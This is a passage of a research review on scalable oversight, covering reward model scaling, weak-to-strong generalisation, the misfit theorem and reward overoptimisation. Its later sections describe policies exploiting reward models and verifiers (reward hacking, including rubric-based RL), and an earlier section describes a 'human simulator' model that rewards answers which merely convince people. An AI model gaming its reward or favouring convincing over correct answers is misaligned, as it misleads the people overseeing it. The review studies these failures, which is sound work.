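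Newer work on probes supports the idea that the most prominent trait tends to have the most influence. Canavan and colleagues found that the character who endorsed a maths solution lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten points. Two less prominent distractions, extra punctuation in one of the solutions and a different tense, lowered it by less than five points and less than two points respectively. Combining a probe trained on easy examples with methods that use no labels sometimes helped, but not reliably.

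One clear advantage of labels on easy examples over no labels is that they can show a model which trait to judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama on pairs of poems in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions only asked which poem was better, and without labels the model did no better than guessing. A few labelled examples could have pointed it to the right trait, but they could equally have pointed it to another trait that the sun poems shared.

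### Which judgements improve with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team ran a much larger test of scale in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as reward models, using 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the better answer was the one with more net votes. They tested the models on data from elsewhere, so all of the results involve a distribution shift. They tracked the test loss, which is high when a model scores the worse answer far above the better one.

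The results depended on the type of judgement:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains an error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.
- On objective tests, where one answer is correct, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
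- On subjective tests, which record the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more training data did not help at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

The objective results give some support to the idea that larger reward models transfer further, since harder tests needed larger models. But loss can rise when a model becomes overconfident, even if it is no less accurate, so the smaller models may have done better than the loss suggests.

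Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 human comparisons of how helpful answers are. Some of these models had the StackExchange training first, and others did not. The table compares their accuracy at two model sizes, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | 7B | 72B | 7B, StackExchange first | 72B, StackExchange first |
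|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.3% | 57.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 71.0% | 69.9% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 58.8% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 63.6% |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 89.8% |

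The tenfold increase in size helped on some tests and slightly hurt on others when the models were trained only on the small dataset. It helped on all six tests, by about 3 to 8 points, when they were trained on StackExchange first. So the benefit of a larger reward model seems to depend on how much preference data it was trained on. On GPQA, the hardest test for people, the best of these four models scored less than ten points above guessing.

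The subjective results may have failed to improve with scale more because of the tests than because of the models. Ordinary users and GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers, while larger reward models trained on StackExchange depended less on length. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human preferences, but not on GPT-4's.

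This bias faded as the training data grew. Early on, the reward model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer was better but only 57% when the shorter one was. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose slowly. The model first learnt to prefer longer answers, which fitted most of the data, then gradually learnt from the exceptions.

This may explain why scale reduced one bias here but left others in place in the GENIES tests. A larger model can make better use of examples that contradict a bias, but only if the training data includes them. The millions of training pairs here included many good short answers, but the few hundred ordinary instructions in GENIES included few or no cases in which someone offers money for disobeying.

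### Polished answers that are wrong

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare model sizes more cleanly in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, because they trained every model on the same 26 million preference pairs. People checked some of the labels, and language models guided by those checks labelled or filtered the rest. One of their tests, RM-Bench, varies style separately from content. In its easy version the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard version the wrong answer does. The table shows accuracy for the reward models built on Qwen3. Its last row comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%.

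| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 90.3% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 54.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Precise instructions, best of four | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 49.1% |

Increasing model size barely improved scores on the easy version but raised them by 15 points on the hard version, as larger models relied less on style. Models improved more slowly at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, gaining 9 points over a 13-fold increase in size.

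Better data made a bigger difference than size. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, an earlier Skywork reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 49.3%, while the new one, built on the same Llama, scored 86.5%. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 56.1%.

Reward models that judge descriptions of images can learn a similar shortcut, judging the text without using the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate overall, but every size did poorly on the most difficult shifts. A training method that gives more weight to examples where the text alone is misleading raised average accuracy on shifted data by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. As with StackExchange, the largest model gained most from examples that contradicted the shortcut.

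### Whether the reward model takes account of the request

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model's judgement changes with what the user asked for, whereas most tests of reward models assume that one response is better for everyone. Zhou and Li generated four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying traits such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, they then wrote a request that it fit better than the other three did. For example, one request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation to use at a community workshop for teenagers.

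This design exposes a reward model that ranks the four responses in the same order for every request, because such a model will be right on exactly half of the pairs and will pick the best response exactly a quarter of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. They reworded each request twice and counted how often the ranking of all four responses stayed the same. The table compares the best purpose-built reward model with general language models of different sizes, prompted to rank the responses.

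| Model | Parameters | Pairs correct | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 7B | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 235B | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 685B | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The larger language models were clearly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one, but they only matched a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model, and their rankings were much less stable. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen2.5 is from an older generation than the other two. Zhou and Li did not train reward models of different sizes on the same data, so their results don't show how model size affects transfer from training.

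The Skywork model in the table scores 93.7% on the original RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, so a model can score high there and still have limited ability to judge what a particular user wants. The version built on Llama 3.1 scores higher on RewardBench (96.4%) but slightly lower on RMGAP (68.0%).

Language models wrote both the requests and the responses in RMGAP, and real users' preferences may be easier or harder to judge. Zhou and Li also did not test whether a reward model that scores well on RMGAP trains a better policy. *RewardBench 2* gives a reason to doubt that accuracy tests in general predict this. Eight reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on that benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-ranked reward model produced the highest-scoring policy.

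## When the human labels are wrong or fit more than one rule

Nearly all the experiments so far assume that the easy tasks are labelled correctly and that somebody knows the right answers to the hard ones. The second assumption already fails for some research-level questions.

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked wrong at first, but when the researchers checked them with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two questions also left a convention open, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

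These errors were found because the model disagreed with the experts. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have been marked correct, and probably nobody would have rechecked it.

Errors in an answer key distort comparisons between models. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong and no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly then scores 45%, and one that answers 98% correctly scores about 88%. No model can score above 90%, so someone comparing the strongest models might conclude that progress had stopped. The same errors would do more harm in training. For example, a reward model trained on the first marking of Astra's answers would have learnt to penalise correct physics.

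### A weaker model as the labeller

To study flawed labels, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples in place of a human. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

In almost every combination of sizes, the student did better than its supervisor. The table gives the performance gap recovered, where 0% means the student only matched its supervisor.

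| Setting | Gap recovered | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

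GPT-4 learned the language tasks from the labels of a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached with correct labels. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap because their accuracy levelled off while the accuracy they could have reached with correct labels kept rising.

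Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by adding two intermediate model sizes between the weakest model and the final student. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next size up, and so on. Accuracy then kept rising as the student grew. The method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

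Reward modelling is the setting closest to the question of whether a reward model can extend human judgement, and it had the worst results. The share recovered rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first learnt to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which replies people preferred. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find that moment, so a developer with only flawed labels could not do the same.

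### Training the student to disagree

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

To reduce this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. The student no longer trains towards the supervisor's label alone but towards a mixture:

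target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and α rises to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student answers "true". Ordinary training pulls the student towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, so training now strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor.

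With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method also used the fact that about half the statements in each dataset were true. This helped in a few cases but is hard to apply when a task has many possible answers.

The confidence loss works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. On these tasks the largest models were already good without any training, so their own answers were worth trusting. If a student were confidently wrong, the loss would make it more confident in its mistake.

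Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes in ordinary training, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This held on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modelling. It is some of the best evidence that scale helps with flawed labels, but the effect may depend on the kind of mistake.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose 70% of the labels on a set of true-or-false questions are correct. If the errors are random, "true" is still the more common label for true statements, and a student with enough data can learn to answer every question correctly. If the labels are wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions, a student can fit them perfectly by learning to reverse its answer on long questions, but it would then be right only 70% of the time.

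Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped as many as a weak supervisor would have got wrong. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained strong model was most or least sure of the right answer. All the sets of labels were equally accurate, but the share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly.

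Burns and colleagues saw the reason more clearly when they trained linear probes on one model's activations for science questions. The supervisor's probe could use only some of the activations, while the student's could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's answers and ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the supervisor's own, the student filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly the supervisor's accuracy.

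Even if we know that labellers are 80% accurate, we therefore know little about how well a model trained on their labels will do. Human mistakes are often systematic, as when nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, and systematic mistakes are the kind a model can learn.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a connection between how much a student disagrees with its supervisor and how much it improves on it:

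student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each error is the average squared difference from the true answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 9 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 5.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The answers are numbers, and training minimises the squared difference from the supervisor's labels.
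- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's labels over the whole distribution of data.

The proof treats each function as a point, and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. If the angle at the student, between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth, were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would lead to a point closer to the supervisor. That point would be in the set because the set is convex, so the student would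 not be the closest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

A second version drops the last two assumptions. It allows the best function in the set to be slightly wrong and the student to learn from a limited number of labels, but this adds some error terms. Halving the terms for limited data takes 16 times as many labels.

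In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement closely matched the misfit. Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to estimate an improvement they can't observe directly. But checking the third assumption does require correct answers, and a student that disagrees with its labels because it is incompetent also has a large misfit.

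The theorem also suggests how scale could hurt. A larger model may be able to learn more functions, including one that reproduces the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The misfit would then be zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. Burns and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but their experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Fine-tuning changed the whole model, and it stopped after a few passes through limited data, when the student might still have been far from the best fit.

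### Two rules that agree on easy cases

Correct labels on easy tasks contain no mistakes for a reward model to learn, but they fit more than one rule. The model could learn to judge whether an answer is correct, or to predict whether a human would call it correct. The two rules give the same result on easy tasks, because people judge those correctly. On hard tasks they differ, and a model that learnt the second rule would reward answers that merely convince people. Theorists call such a model a human simulator.

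More easy labels don't solve this. Labels that both rules predict are no evidence for one rule over the other, whether there are 1,000 of them or a million. The model then learns whichever rule is easier to find in training, given what it learnt in pretraining.

Labels with human mistakes are worse, because they fit the wrong rule better than the right one. If people misjudge 10 of the 1,000 answers, the rule "is this correct?" fits 990 labels, while "would a human call this correct?" fits all 1,000. This is an argument for training only on tasks easy enough to label without mistakes, even if harder ones would be more informative.

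The most useful examples are those where people's first judgement was wrong and someone later established the right answer. For instance, a model that simulated the experts' first judgement would fail on the physics problems where Astra corrected them. Clymer and colleagues used the same principle in their probing tests by choosing cases where a reward model's likely shortcuts give the wrong result. However, such examples can only rule out that a model is simulating people who make mistakes that others have already found. A model that predicts what the best experts would conclude after careful checking would get all of these examples right but still fail wherever those experts are wrong.

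One reason to expect larger models to learn the better rule is that predicting text well requires keeping track of what is true, since much text depends on it. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also represent, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked. They found that even fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can make the truth easier to read from a model's activations. On a selection of their language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy with the original pretrained models and similar probes reached 78% after this fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on correct labels achieved 82%.

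But people wrote most of the text that models learn from, so predicting it well also requires knowing what people believe and which mistakes they make. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at this. The evidence on today's models is mixed. Larger models were not reliably better at estimating which exam questions students would find hard, but Lugoloobi and Russell found that probes predicted human difficulty slightly more accurately from larger models' activations. If both concepts get clearer with scale, generalisation to hard tasks depends on which one the easy labels elicit, and accuracy on easy tasks doesn't show which one that is.

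### Models with two sets of answers

Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. Here too, a probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two are the same in her prompts. They differ in Bob's prompts, so testing the probe on those shows directly which one it learned.

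Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules that a person might use. For example, Bob assumes that a region's largest city is its capital, and judges a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

They scored each probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, scoring 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

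The share varied widely between tasks. It was 92% for review sentiment, 81% for addition and 40% for science exam questions. On two other datasets, the floor and ceiling were so close that the percentages are meaningless.

The rule a probe learnt depended on which layer of the network it was trained on. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the correct answer. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output and reproduced Bob's mistakes. Both kinds of probe could do well on Alice's questions, so a developer who chose a layer by accuracy alone might have picked a bad one. Mallen and colleagues instead chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, a method that requires only easy labels.

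They also tried two methods that look for a direction in the activations on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. These recovered less of the gap, 54% each, but rarely followed the model's output. With these methods, a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions was likely to do well on Bob's hard ones, which was much less true of probes trained on labels. So there may be a trade-off between a method's accuracy and how well people can predict that accuracy where they cannot check it.

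Averaged over all the probing methods and datasets, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions rose with the capability of the pretrained model, which supports the view that larger models represent the truth more clearly. A related method flags activations that look unusual compared with those from Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95, but the score did not differ significantly between models. The method could warn people not to trust an output even if it couldn't identify the right answer.

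Bob is a much simpler alternative to the truth than a human judge would be. The models learnt Bob's rules in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a real model learns about people throughout pretraining. The experiment also tested whether probes follow the model's output, not whether they follow human opinion. A model's middle layers could represent what people believe as clearly as what is true, in which case choosing an early layer would not help separate the two.

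### Two ways the experiments may be too easy

Burns and colleagues concede two important differences between their experiments and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make their results look too good.

They call the first imitation saliency. Their strong models' training did little to teach them the mistakes smaller language models make, so the supervisor was difficult to imitate. Future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human mistakes easily. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes in these experiments, but that trend could reverse with human labels.

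To test an extreme case, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in a sentence of the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit the supervisor's labels just by repeating the opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although some tasks still showed a real improvement. So good results with a supervisor that is hard to imitate are weak evidence of how well a student would do with one that is easy to imitate.

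The second difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data already included human answers to similar questions, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to learn from.

Burns and colleagues checked this with image models trained on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
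|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their supervisor even though neither had seen a classification label before, so leakage cannot explain the whole effect. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, as in chess. This is a reason to doubt that the share generally rises as it does on the language tasks, though two students of different designs are not enough to establish a scaling trend.

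### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor and the student on data from the same distribution, but people who supervise a very capable model will also have to judge kinds of work they haven't seen before.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the AlexNet experiment with this change. AlexNet learnt from ordinary photographs and then labelled corrupted ones, which covered 19 types of corruption. On 11 of these types, the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

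Using several supervisors gave better results. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which that was. In a test on language models, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion parameters supervised one of 7 billion. The supervisors had learnt to judge how helpful replies are and then had to judge how harmless they are. The method did 33% better than the best alternative. It depends on supervisors making different mistakes, but all human experts may share some.

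Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models more thoroughly. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness, one of them labelled by an AI model, and three about harmlessness. A small model, the supervisor, learnt from correct labels on one dataset and then labelled more of that dataset to train a larger model, the student. They then tested both models on the other two datasets of the same type. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the student was than the supervisor, averaged over the datasets, after ordinary training on the supervisor's labels.

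| Supervisor and student | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 8B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | −0.2 | 2.1 |

Le and colleagues emphasise that success on one dataset often fails to carry over to others. Models trained on correct labels, which represent the best achievable accuracy, outscored the students by an average of 1.0 point when tested on the same dataset and 6.4 points on other datasets. But the students still beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets.

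Le and colleagues estimate that the supervisor's mistakes caused only 1.2 points of the larger, 6.4-point shortfall, and that the rest would have remained with correct labels. For these reward models, a mismatch between the training data and the test accounted for much more of the shortfall than wrong labels did.

This may not hold when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. Here the gap between the supervisor and the best achievable result on the same dataset was at most about five points, so the student had few extra mistakes to learn. Such small gaps also make the percentage recovered useless as a measure. In one case, an improvement of 0.8 points counted as recovering about 1,000% of the gap. So these figures don't show that reward modelling has improved since Burns and colleagues recovered 10% of the gap.

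The confidence loss worked well on the language tasks but was unreliable for these reward models, where it did better than ordinary training on the same dataset in only 6 of 12 cases. Le and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of the original pretrained model. The penalty cut the part of the shortfall due to the supervisor's mistakes to 0.2 points. This fits the idea that training should bring out what a model has already learned without changing the model much. Even so, one Qwen3 student trained this way scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on another dataset. The study tested only one pair of sizes in each model family, so it can't show whether larger students do better.

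### Learning from how a supervisor changed

Another option is to copy only what a weak model has learnt from its own training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at maths through reinforcement learning and scored 51.3% on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7% but fell to about 50% when trained to imitate the smaller model, because it picked up that model's limitations.

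They then compared the smaller model before and after its reinforcement learning, and used the change as a reward:

reward = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

The reward is positive for text that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for text it made less likely, so the small model's original probabilities cancel out. With this reward, the same student rose to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which started far above the small model at 72.5%, rose to 77.6%.

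The small model had trained on maths problems with checkable answers, so its reward signal was accurate. The result therefore shows how a weak model can pass on good supervision, but doesn't show that a student can overcome bad supervision. The method also has no simple equivalent for human labellers. Their judgements combine what they have learnt about a task with all their other beliefs, and there is no earlier version of each person to subtract.

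## Training a policy against a reward model on hard tasks

A reward model that scores 95% of answers correctly can still harm a policy trained against it, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a reward model accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and a policy samples answers to a problem until the reward model accepts one. The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how hard the problem is for the policy.

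| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, about five in six accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't change this share.

Training the policy can make the reward model less accurate on the policy's answers. Suppose the wrong answers that the reward model accepts all end with a confident summary. Training makes such summaries more common, until nearly every wrong answer has one and the reward model accepts it. The reward model is still 95% accurate on the original policy's answers, but it now misjudges most of what the trained policy writes on hard problems. So a developer needs something closer to worst-case accuracy, which depends on whether the policy can find any wrong answers that score highly.

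Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the first of these effects in programming. They had models rewrite each program until it passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the programs that passed. These programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. If wrong programs did any harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

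*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving with more samples if most of the very highest-scoring answers are correct. Average accuracy is not enough to tell whether this is the case.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can safely optimise against a reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

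They tracked how far the policy had moved by its divergence from the starting policy. A divergence of 6 means that a typical answer from the new policy is about 400 times more probable under that policy than under the old one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
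- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

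Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. However, this only extended d from about 2.4 to 3.2.

As reward models grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was the same at every size. Larger reward models could therefore withstand more optimisation and led to better policies. Small changes in β can move the peak a lot. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a score of 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. If β is 0.1, the peak is 2.5 but takes about 200 billion samples, which is too many to draw in practice.

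Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

One of their examples shows the effect and a weakness of the method. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" from ten samples. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and these curves can't show when a policy exploits those mistakes.

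### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M). On this curve, a further gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, and on that curve the same gain would take about 150 million.

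They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. If easy comparisons generalise poorly to hard prompts, p is small, and a tenfold fall in p is as harmful as losing nine tenths of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not measure p for easy and hard prompts.

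*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not avoid overoptimisation.

A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, then used them to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered directly. But the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy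 trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the direct judge peaked at 961.

The gold model also answered directly, so it may share quirks with the judges that did well. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The benefit of size seems more robust, since larger direct judges produced better policies even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

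In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a verifier's errors during training. The verifier, a language model, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy for each checklist item it judged the policy's answer to have met. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the newly credited items a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

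| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

Even the better verifier was wrong about new credits much more often than its 92% agreement suggests. In medicine, the 14B- and 32B-parameter policies exploited the weaker verifier about as much as the 7B policy. This fits the earlier finding that the judge's quality matters more than the policy's size.

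Accurate verification also did not ensure better answers overall. When judges compared whole answers without the checklist, they preferred those from the policy before training, even when the better verifier had supplied the rewards. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained policy's answers had become less concise and less factually correct.

### On harder prompts

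All these studies used test prompts of broadly the same kind as the training prompts. Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mostly because optimisation pushes answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. On harder prompts, the answers may lie outside that range from the start, so true quality would probably peak earlier. No published study appears to have fitted these curves to a reward model trained only on easy tasks, let alone at several sizes.

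The closest test is in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath policy wrote solutions step by step, and a verifier kept only the most promising partial solutions. The paper compared this search with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was right. The table shows the search's advantage in percentage points, with a verifier that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

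| Levels of MATH used in training | Test level | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| All except 4 | 4 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| All | 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search helped when it produced one solution but did much worse than independent sampling at 32 solutions, because the verifier often discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded. Leaving level 5 out of training lowered the score by another 8.9 points at 32 solutions. But leaving out level 4 lowered it by 6.5 points, even though the training data still included harder problems. Much of the loss may therefore come from testing on an unfamiliar level rather than a harder one. The policy's training also left out the same problems, so the verifier may not account for all of the loss.

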